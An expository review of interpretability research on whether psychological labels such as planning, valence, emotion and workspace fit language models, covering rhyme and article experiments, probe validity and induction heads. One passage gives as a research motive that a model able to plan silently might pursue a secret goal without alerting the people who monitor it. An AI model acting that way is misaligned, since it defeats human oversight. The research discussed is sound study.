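In another task, the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, and the earliest feature that passed the test was active at the word "find" in the instructions. In most wordings of the task, "find" would come before "tetrahedral". If it did here, the feature could hardly have been a plan for the formula, because activity at one word cannot depend on later words.

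Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give separate names to what probes and interventions find. A planning-compatible representation is activity from which a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better than it can from activity elsewhere. A causally active planning site is one where replacing the activity changes the rhyme. The second definition requires a causal effect only on the rhyme, so a site could qualify even if it had no influence on the words leading up to it.

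Maar and colleagues define forward and backward planning much as Hanna and Ameisen do, but measure them differently. Applied to rhyming couplets, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | What researchers have to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning-compatible representation (Ma and Rui) | A probe reads the coming rhyme best from activity at or before the newline | Found at the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models |
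| Causally active site (Ma and Rui) | Replacing activity changes the rhyme | At the newline, found in one of 14 models |
| Future word plus influence on earlier words (Nainani and colleagues) | Suppressing a feature removes the future word and changes the words before it | Not found in Gemma-2-2B |
| Forward and backward planning (Hanna and Ameisen) | A representation causes the rhyme and makes the earlier words suit it | Forward planning in larger Qwen3 models, little backward planning |
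| Forward and backward planning (Maar and colleagues) | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line leads to its rhyme without the first line present | Found in all 23 models |

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models. But the last two rows both include models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so the choice of models alone cannot explain why one team found little backward planning and the other found it everywhere.

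### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest evidence comes from a simpler task than writing poetry. They gave five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", the model needs some information about a noun it has not yet written.

The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4B model did better, the 8B model did better still, and the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Not knowing the answer does not explain every failure. In a similar task, where there are five dogs and four leave, models below 14B could work out that one was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

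Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look inside the models. A transcoder is a second program, trained to reproduce the output of one block of the model's neurons using features, only a few of which are active at a time. At the word "is", the 14B model had active features for accounting and for words beginning with "acc". These activated other features that made the model more likely to output "an".

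The researchers then needed a rule for picking out such features automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They ran two interventions:

- In cases where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero. The model did worse, but only where the right answer was "an".
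- In cases where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the activity of its planning features by five. The model did much better where the right answer was "an" and hardly any better where it was "a".

Boosting random features did not help. The second intervention also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which suggests they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. When these models failed to write "an", far fewer of their planning features were active than when they succeeded.

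A less interesting possibility is that the accountant feature raises the score of "an" directly, without any intermediate step, because the two often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore passes through other features, including those that favour an article.

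The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case it is only starting that word when it writes "an". They reply that the models also get "there is 1 dog left" right, where "is 1 dog" is much less plausible as a single unit. This is a reasonable reply, but it shows that the explanation fails for the dog example, not for "an accountant".

### Why two teams disagree about couplets

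Hanna and Ameisen next collected the first lines of 985 couplets and had the models write the second lines. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its features suggested that it did little to prepare the rhyme in advance. Near the end of the second line, features that recognise the end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound to rhyme with, and the model brings that information forward.

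To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added features for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which the researchers count as forward planning. The words before the rhyme changed too, which raises the question of whether they led up to the new rhyme.

The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines, then asked the model to supply it while still pushing the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered words had not made it easier to reach, and there was little sign of backward planning. Some circuits in the larger models did contain features for a particular word slightly ahead of time, such as "night" before "in the night". Adding these features to prose sometimes produced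 a whole suitable phrase, but the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after testing 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the end of the first line, using the difference between its average activity on lines with one rhyme and its average activity on lines with another. This shifted the rhyme in every model.

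A model that improvises could pass that part of the test. If it attends to the first line only when it needs a rhyme, it will pick up the altered sound and use it. It could meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition in the same way. Retaining a sound until it is needed is enough for "forward planning" on either definition, so the evidence for planning has to come from the words between the first line and the rhyme.

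Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test to check whether a line leads up to its last word. They took the second line of a model's couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and deleted its last word and the whole first line. The model then had to supply a last word with no sign that it was completing a rhyme. If the line had been leading up to a word like "trick", the model should produce the original rhyme more often than chance. Every model did, and lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates. Maar and colleagues therefore call implicit planning "a universal mechanism".

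The two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing towards the new rhyme while the model chose the last word, and a strong push could hide a small contribution from the words before it. The regeneration test applies no push at that stage, so a slight contribution shows up. But that contribution might come from the poem's subject. A first line about stars that ends in "night" will tend to produce a second line about the sky, which may end in "light" without any plan to rhyme. Steering reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The first line stays the same while the rhyme changes, but an average over lines ending in "light" and "bright" may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound.

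Steering strength is a further complication. When Jacopin repeated the steering on three of the 23 models, the same setting produced changes of very different sizes, and it made one model rhyme less and another rhyme more. Maar and colleagues also report stronger evidence in larger models. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much preparation counts as "planning". Above-chance preparation appears common, at least on the regeneration test, while strong preparation for a rhyme several words away looks rare in the Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied.

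### Does the plan have to be at the newline?

Ma and Rui looked for where models store the rhyme. They used pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activity at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear", as one ending in "someone would appear" did.

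Copying the activity at the last word worked in nearly all the models. Copying it at the newline produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and close to 0% of the time in every other model. The 63% figure is uncertain because it comes from five pairs of prompts (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the newline.

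Probes could still decode the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Attention may just have copied it there, without later layers using it. A researcher who defined planning by decodability would have concluded that these models plan, based on activity that had almost no effect on the rhyme.

In a stress test published in September 2026, Jacopin examined how much of the Claude result holds in small open models. He tried seven combinations of model, feature-finding program and rhyme, using models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He split the original finding into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that the newline holds a representation of the planned word.

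The first claim generalized, with the effect concentrated at a single position in all seven combinations. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was much smaller. The location may therefore reflect only where an intervention affects the output most directly. In five of the seven combinations, the effect was too small to make the model likely to write the injected word.

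The prompts in that experiment stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin instead ended the prompts at the newline, intervened there, and had the models write the whole line. He collected 8,640 lines across all conditions, including lines written without any intervention. In one set, injecting the feature for "around" made "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but it didn't change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ended in the poem's original rhyme.

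When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word had already appeared before the end, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme fell from 20 without the intervention to 4 with it. With those lines included, the number rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which looks like weak evidence of a redirected plan, but some of those lines merely repeated the injected word. He decided on the exclusion after seeing the data and reports it as exploratory.

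In his last experiment, which did not rely on features, he took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and copied all of the newline's activity from one poem to the other in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he copied nothing. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

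Jacopin describes the second and third claims as "not recovered" rather than refuted. His models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. His method of finding features favours those that write a word immediately, so it could miss a plan in some other form. The features he suppressed were also inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so, unlike Lindsey and colleagues, he never tested the removal of an active plan there. The copying experiment avoids these problems but covers only one model. An earlier version of the paper presented improvisation as a finding, but he withdrew that claim after reviewers objected.

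This caution is justified. The Gemma-3-27B result fits the idea that only larger models have a planning site at the newline, but Llama-3.1-70B is even larger and shows no sign of one, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

It is also unclear why a plan should have to be at the newline. A model could store the rhyme at the last word of the first line and use it to select every word of the second. That would be planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but Jacopin's and Ma and Rui's tests at the newline would miss it. The newline became important because Lindsey and colleagues found a plan there in one model. In Maar and colleagues' analysis of Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attended to both the last word of the first line and the newline while the model wrote the second line, though they mostly affected its output near the end of that line.

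### Is choosing "an" a kind of planning?

Causal definitions are an improvement. Gemma-2-2B could have passed Nainani and colleagues' test on the carrot couplet but failed, and other researchers can repeat the test even if their intuitions about machine minds differ. However, researchers still have to decide whether meeting these causal conditions counts as planning, so the operationalization problem remains.

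That decision affects whether the accountant example, Hanna and Ameisen's best case of planning, counts as planning. Nainani and colleagues require a change in at least one word between the next word and the planned one. In this example the next word is "an" and the planned word is "accountant", so there is no word between them. On a strict reading, the example could never count, however good the causal evidence. Nainani and colleagues say that their definitions are not meant to be complete, and they could relax this condition, but no experiment on the model could settle whether they should.

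The features do not settle whether the model plans either. Hanna and Ameisen observe that their planning features seem simply to represent the planned word, and are not confined to situations that call for planning. The accounting feature would presumably also be active when the model reads an article about accountants. They searched for features tied to a particular word, so they would have missed any feature for planning in general. They found a use of an ordinary feature, so inferring planning from its activity alone would be a weak reverse inference.

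One reason to doubt that "an" reflects a plan is that a system with no goals would need the same mechanism. Training teaches a model to predict the next word, and the right article depends on which noun is likely to follow. Suppose that the noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.6, "auditor" with probability 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3. If an article comes next, then

P("an") = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

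To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model has to represent the likely nouns and let them influence the article. It could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions by expecting the word "accountant" without aiming at it. One could reply that the distinction between expecting and aiming means little for a system that writes what it predicts. Writing "an" makes "accountant" more likely and "bookkeeper" almost impossible, much as it would if the model were aiming at "accountant".

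The difference between "a" and "an" gives another reason to doubt the label "planning". Removing the planning features did not impair the models' choice of article when the right one was "a", which is more common and which the models write by default. So a model seems to plan when it writes "an accountant" and hardly at all when it writes "a biologist", although the two sentences pose the same problem. This is easier to explain if the mechanism corrects a default than if planning is a general capacity that the model applies to sentences of this kind.

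Psychologists who study speech call it planning when people prepare a word before saying it, and Maar and colleagues compare language models to speakers in this way. Choosing "an" to fit the upcoming word "accountant" easily meets that standard. But planning a holiday involves more: setting a goal, comparing ways to reach it, and putting the steps in order. Hanna and Ameisen themselves describe planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to achieve a goal, whereas the article task has one step and two options.

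None of the definitions in the table requires a model to compare alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by measuring whether a model considers valid continuations other than the one it writes. It reports that models preserve information about correct continuations they do not use, and that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. The preserved information is evidence that models represent the alternatives. To show that a model weighs them, an intervention would have to make one alternative less attractive and change the model's choice for that reason.

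Whether choosing "an" before "accountant" counts as planning matters because people draw conclusions from the word "planning". Hanna and Ameisen study planning partly because a model that could plan without writing its plans down might pursue a secret goal without alerting the people who monitor it. A reader who learns that planning "emerges with scale" might take success on the article task as an early sign of that ability.

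The evidence gives little support for that step. Hanna and Ameisen say that their models use different circuits for different planning tasks, and call these abilities piecemeal. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads important for rhyming contribute little when a model answers questions. The tasks share a pattern, in which features for a later word influence the features that choose earlier ones, so a coarse description would still group them together. But that similarity doesn't show that a model able to choose the right article for an upcoming noun can also keep a goal hidden through a long series of actions. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in the Qwen3 models they tested, and recommend monitoring larger ones. For that purpose, researchers would learn more from a task that requires the model to take several steps towards a result and find another route when they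 block the first.

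## Does complete access to a network remove the circularity?

Researchers who disagree about whether an open language model plans have plenty of data about it. They can record every unit separately, at every layer and token, whereas one voxel in a brain scan averages the activity of many thousands of neurons. Because a model keeps nothing from one run to the next, unlike a person who sees the same picture twice, researchers can also make two runs identical up to the one sentence they change.

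Interventions are more precise too. Researchers can swap one concept for another inside a model, leave the rest of its activity alone and see how the answer changes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call one such swap an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Researchers can also retrain a model and repeat every measurement to see what the training changed.

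If the circularity came from a shortage of data, complete access to a network should remove it. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data is enough in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applying neuroscientists' methods to a microprocessor that engineers already understood.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 main transistors (switches) connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record the activity of every transistor and disable any of them.

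"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treats three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so it covered only ten seconds of each game starting up.

The lesion study forced one transistor at a time to stay on and tested whether the chip still drew each game's first frame. Doing this to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of those 186 would be Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors.

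Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. One game might need a particular operation during startup that the other two don't need until later. Anyone with the simulation can check that Donkey Kong does not start without a given transistor. Even with complete, noise-free lesion data, it would be wrong to conclude from this that the transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong.

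Other methods had similar problems. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by the stimulus that makes it fire most, so Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's switching rate with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched much more often at a particular brightness. The researchers knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they examined have no direct part in setting brightness, and they suspect this pattern came from differences between stages of the game.

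The researchers had more success when they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Two patterns followed the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are important to how the chip works, but the researchers identified them by comparing the patterns with a list of 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

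One reply is that these methods were weak. Jonas and Kording concede that their tools were "classic" ones taught in graduate courses, and that newer methods might have revealed more. Interpretability researchers now have better tools, such as path patching, which swaps in activity from another input instead of forcing a component to stay on. If Jonas and Kording had run two programs that added different numbers and exchanged activity between them, they might well have found the adder.

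"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" lists three things that would have helped its researchers: better data analysis, control over the exact code that the chip was running, and a theory that told them to look for adders. The last two are a better task and a better idea of what the system does. Even with control over the code, the researchers would first have needed a reason to write programs that add. Complete access makes tasks and theories easier to test, but a researcher still has to supply them.

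A chip tolerates much less damage than a brain or a language model, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from processors to brains. Their result shows that researchers can have complete data and still apply the wrong label, but it does not show that better experiments would fail.

### Testing a label for "valence"

Psychologists have long had to justify labels for things they cannot observe directly, and have developed several kinds of evidence for construct validity. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied four of them to a direction in language models that seems to represent valence, or whether an outcome is good or bad. The label matters in practice because some researchers would treat a valence direction as a sign of how well a model is faring. Earlier in 2026, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov proposed a "functional welfare axis" based on reward-related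 directions in models trained on mazes.

Li and colleagues also had the models navigate a maze in text. Each game had fifteen moves. One kind of tile added 15 points and another subtracted 15, and at some point an unavoidable wind carried the model onto one or the other. In half of the games, a message three steps earlier told the model which kind of tile it would be. The other half had the same setup but no warning. The researchers subtracted a model's average activity after bad outcomes from its average activity after good ones, and treated the difference as the candidate valence direction.

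Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing. After the wind, the model learned the result either as a number, such as +15, or as a sentence saying that the wind had added fifteen points. Li and colleagues built the direction from games with numbers, then tested whether it also separated good outcomes from bad ones in games with sentences. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), for which guessing gives 0.5, and calculated how much of the signal carried over:

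share retained = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

In the model Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.670 with numbers and 0.648 with sentences:

0.148 / 0.170 ≈ 0.87

The share was at least 0.87 in all five models tested, including a retrained copy of Qwen3-4B. When the direction was built from sentences and tested on numbers, the share was lower in four of the five models, falling to 0.37 in Gemma-3-4B. On the whole, though, the direction does not depend on particular wording.

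Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not respond to things it is not supposed to measure. If the direction measures how good the outcome was, a warning beforehand should make no difference once the model knows the result. Li and colleagues built the direction from games with a warning and tested it on games without one, giving the same number afterwards in both. The AUROC in Qwen3-4B fell from 0.830 to 0.580:

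0.080 / 0.330 ≈ 0.24

The share ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 across the five models. All five correctly answered every question about whether the wind had raised or lowered the score, so they had interpreted the result correctly.

In a further experiment on Qwen3-4B, the researchers used transcripts that did not state the change in score and replaced the warning with its opposite, leaving everything else unchanged. One turn after the wind, the average difference between good and bad outcomes had slightly reversed. Replacing the sentence about where the wind had put the model removed only 18% of the difference, though that sentence gave a location and not a score.

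Nomological evidence concerns whether a measure relates to other quantities as the theory predicts. If the direction registers expected value, its readings for good and bad outcomes should move further apart as the wind approaches. This happened in three of the four original models, but the opposite happened in Gemma-3-4B. The direction should also help predict how many points the model will collect in the rest of the game. In the original models, it contributed less than 4% of what the full set of predictors explained, below the 10% minimum that Li and colleagues had set in advance for a substantial contribution.

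They tested whether Qwen3-4B's moves depend causally on the direction. When they pushed the model along it by as much as a real warning would, 3.8% of its moves changed, compared with at most 1% for random pushes of the same size. A real warning of a bad outcome changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, and removing the direction left the effect of the warnings almost intact. Moves differed between games with good and bad warnings 31.3% of the time before the removal and 30.3% after it. A researcher who had only pushed the model along the direction might have concluded that the model uses it to decide where to go.

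The direction can therefore steer the model without being the main way warnings affect it. But this test may understate the direction's role, because the researchers removed it only at the current token and at no more than three layers. The model could have recovered the information from earlier tokens, much as GPT-2's backup heads take over from its name-mover heads.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to score well in mazes and repeated the measurements. The direction's contribution to predicting future points rose from about 3% to 38%, and removing the direction at three layers reduced the effect of the warnings by 19%, up from 2%. The share of the signal that carried over from games with a warning to games without one rose only from 0.24 to 0.40. A second training run with different settings produced smaller changes, so these figures may not be typical.

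The direction can still be called "value-related", because it carries information about good and bad outcomes and can influence what the model does. The result counts against calling it "the valence of the outcome" if that means a quantity that is the same however the model learned of the outcome. But some theories of emotion make expectation part of valence, so that a dreaded loss differs from a sudden one. On those theories the warning should matter, and the same result would count in favour of the valence label. The experiment cannot determine which theory is right, so anyone who wants to use the direction as an indicator of welfare needs to say which one they mean.

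### When two probes are equally accurate

A probe can have the same weakness even if it never makes a mistake on its test. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, demonstrates this with two scores. Let T be what the probe is supposed to measure, for example whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let N be a nuisance, something different that tends to accompany T, such as praise for the food. Each is 1 if the review contains the praise and 0 if it does not. The first score is T alone. The second is T + αN, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

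| Review | T | N | First score: T | Second score: T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1 and the usual test of a probe cannot distinguish them. But if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, the first score stays the same and the second changes by 0.5.

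To see how often this happens with real probes, Klein trained many on the activity of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He then edited the texts to change only the nuisance and measured how far each probe's score moved, as a share of the average gap between the two classes it was supposed to separate. A value of 0 means the edit had no net effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as changing the target.

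In one set of tests, opinions of the food and the service agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Nine of the probes of Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent in accuracy, yet editing what a review said about the food moved their service scores by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap. Among equally accurate probes for telling biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, changing the person's gender moved the score by 0.09 to 0.42. Accuracy did not indicate which probes were less sensitive to these irrelevant attributes, since its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 and changed sign from one subject to another.

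Most of the problem came from the examples used to train the probes. In ordinary product reviews, people write "I" or "my" about equally often whether they are pleased or not. When Klein selected training reviews so that 90% of the negative ones used the first person and 90% of the positive ones did not, the probes learned to associate the first person with negative reviews. Adding or removing a first-person word then moved a typical probe's sentiment score by 0.12 to 0.17 of the gap. Without this imbalance in the training set, the systematic effect mostly disappeared.

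Klein also found that researchers can reduce the nuisance's effect by choosing the probe that does best on cases where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food. When he did this and included probes designed to ignore the nuisance, the effect of the food on Qwen2.5-7B's service scores fell from 0.69 to 0.34, while the AUROC fell by only 0.007.

Some caution is necessary because language models wrote most of the edits and checked all of them, and some edits meant to remove only a "not" also made the opinion stronger. More fundamentally, even a complete record of a model's activity does not list the other things a probe might be measuring, so a researcher has to name a nuisance before testing for it. For instance, someone had to suspect that deception probes might respond to instructions to lie.

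### Functional emotions and a global workspace

Two groups at Anthropic applied psychological terms to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2026, and asked for different things before doing so.

Sofroniew and colleagues reported that Claude has "functional emotions". Goldenberg's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) explains that they mean patterns of perception and behaviour like those of people under the influence of an emotion, and do not claim that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises their evidence. They found directions for emotion concepts that generalized across contexts. Similar emotions had similar directions, and the main differences between them corresponded roughly to valence and arousal, which psychologists often use to arrange human emotions. Steering the model along these directions changed its preferences and how often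 it misbehaved.

This satisfies a fairly weak definition. Goldenberg notes that emotions in people and other animals reorganize attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. He finds that Claude's representations affect its output without producing this reorganization. It is also unclear whose emotion the directions represent. Claude distinguishes the present speaker's emotion from the other speaker's, but its directions for the present speaker overlap with those the researchers extracted from stories about other people. An active "fear" direction might therefore mean only that the text is about someone who is afraid.

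Gurnee and colleagues borrowed their term from global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized systems that work separately and unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all those systems at once.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues require five properties before they call a set of representations "workspace-like". They began with the first, that the model can put the contents into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

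J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the model's activity at that layer, and h_final is its activity at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is the rate at which h_final changes when h_ℓ changes slightly. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts. They then used the average to find a direction for each word in the vocabulary that generally makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. They use the term "J-space" for the states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

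They then tested all five properties. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives these examples:

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report the contents | Ask it to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" in the J-space | It says that it was thinking of rugby |
| It can change them on request | Tell it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appears in the J-space |
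| It uses them to reason | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | It answers 6 instead of 8 |
| Different tasks can use the same contents | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, language, continent and currency | All four answers change to match |
| Routine processing does not need them | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while it reads a Spanish passage | It calls the language French but continues the passage in Spanish |

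The first result follows partly from the way the researchers found the J-space, as they acknowledge, but the other four could have turned out differently. The last is discriminant evidence because it concerns something the swap should not affect. If the swap had disrupted the model's handling of Spanish in general, the continuation would have changed too.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space matters more for reporting than the rest of the model's activity. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part with equal strength.

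The word "workspace" therefore has better support here than "emotion" does, because Gurnee and colleagues set out more properties that the model could have lacked. They also list properties of the brain's workspace that the model lacks or may lack. One is ignition, the sudden jump to strong, widespread activity when a stimulus enters awareness. The discussion of ignition is a small example of how researchers can improve a category in rounds. Dehaene and Naccache at first objected that the study had not demonstrated it, and suggested giving the model gradually stronger evidence. Anthropic's researchers later added an analysis in which the early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while the J-space soon settled on one interpretation.

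Other differences are harder to resolve by experiment. The brain's workspace depends on loops that keep information active, whereas a language model's activity passes through the layers in one direction for each token. The brain may also have cells dedicated to the workspace, while the J-space uses the same units as everything else. Dehaene and Naccache consider the loops a key difference, though they think generating text token by token might partly make up for it. They think the lack of dedicated cells hardly matters to whether a machine could be conscious. Both judgements may be right, but they come from a theory of what a workspace is for. This is the abstraction problem again, and more recordings from Claude would not show which differences to ignore.

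### Models have read about the states we look for

Language models are in one respect a harder case than brains, because the labels come from human psychology and the models learned from large amounts of text in which people describe their own psychological states. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that the statements in standard personality questionnaires appear on the web, so a model's answers may reflect familiarity with the questionnaire instead of a trait. Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Researchers therefore have to validate a questionnaire designed for people again on models before the models' scores mean anything.

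The problem extends to internal activity. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linking hypothesis" for an assumption that connects something measurable in a model with something measurable in people. For example, a researcher might assume that people would judge two concepts to be alike if the concepts have similar patterns of activity in the model. The finding that Claude's emotion directions are arranged by valence and arousal relies on such an assumption. But people use similar words in similar situations, so a model could acquire the same arrangement by learning which words occur together.

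*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how well word associations alone can identify emotions. Part of Sofroniew and colleagues' evidence came from stories about emotions in which the writer was not allowed to name the emotion. The replication used new stories of this kind and replaced the language model with a vector for each word that is the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors for a story's words identified which of twelve emotions the story was about in 41–51% of cases, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The average also distinguished each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on topics not used in training.

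A list of word vectors has no changing internal state, so it cannot be in anything like an emotional state. Success at decoding emotions from such stories is therefore weak evidence that a model has emotional states of its own. The replication could not use the original stories, which Anthropic has not released, and it does not explain why steering changed what Claude did. That causal evidence is stronger, but a model that has read many accounts of how frightened people behave might imitate them when researchers steer it towards "fear". A more informative experiment would look for an effect of fear that people seldom write about, since the model could hardly have learned it from their descriptions.

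## How far can a mechanism be described without naming a behaviour?

Researchers could avoid arguments about words like "fear" by not using them. They would describe what the parts of a model do to numbers and tokens, and leave open whether any of it amounts to an emotion, a plan or a lie. Descriptions of a model can be arranged on a rough scale, from those that claim least to those that claim most:

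| Kind of description | Example | What it refers to besides the model's parts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and activity | This unit's activity is 2.1 | For parameters, nothing; for activity, an input |
| Local operation | This head copies the token that came next last time | A set of inputs and an effect on the output |
| Algorithm | The network adds two angles | The function that the steps compute |
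| Role in a task | This head helps to supply the indirect object | A task and a way of scoring it |
| Psychological capacity | The model plans | A task, a score and a view of what planning is |

A researcher can list all of a model's parameters without running it. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, someone who has this list still does not understand how the network generalizes to new cases. Describing a unit's activity requires something from outside the model, because a unit has no activity until someone supplies an input.

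### Induction heads

Induction is the best-known local operation in language models. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat", the word that followed "cat" the first time, and makes it more likely to come next. It relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, as in the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties, which they test on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one earlier (prefix matching), and it must raise that token's logit (copying). The usual induction score measures only prefix matching:

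score = average attention from the second copy of each token to the token that followed its first copy

A head that always attended to the right place would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

This definition needs no psychological label, but it refers to behaviour because it concerns what the head does with a certain kind of input. Olsson and colleagues had earlier devised a test that used only a model's parameters, but they adopted the behavioural definition because parameters are much more complicated to analyse in large models that also contain blocks of neurons. Whether a head meets the definition also depends on the choice of inputs. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that attend like induction heads when a prompt contains worked examples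 but not when it contains random repeated tokens, so they are not induction heads by the standard definition.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed, much more broadly, that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured it by comparing the model's loss, a penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, at the 50th and 500th tokens. This measure improved suddenly during training, when induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. They considered the evidence strong for small models made only of attention heads, but mainly correlational for large ones.

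Many other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should write "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, applied both measures to 12 models. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples illustrate. They identified function-vector heads by averaging each head's output over prompts for one task, inserting the average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, and checking whether the right answer became more likely. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy only about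 as much as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. On the loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, although the difference shrank with model size. Whether induction heads drive in-context learning therefore depends on how that behavioural label is operationalized.

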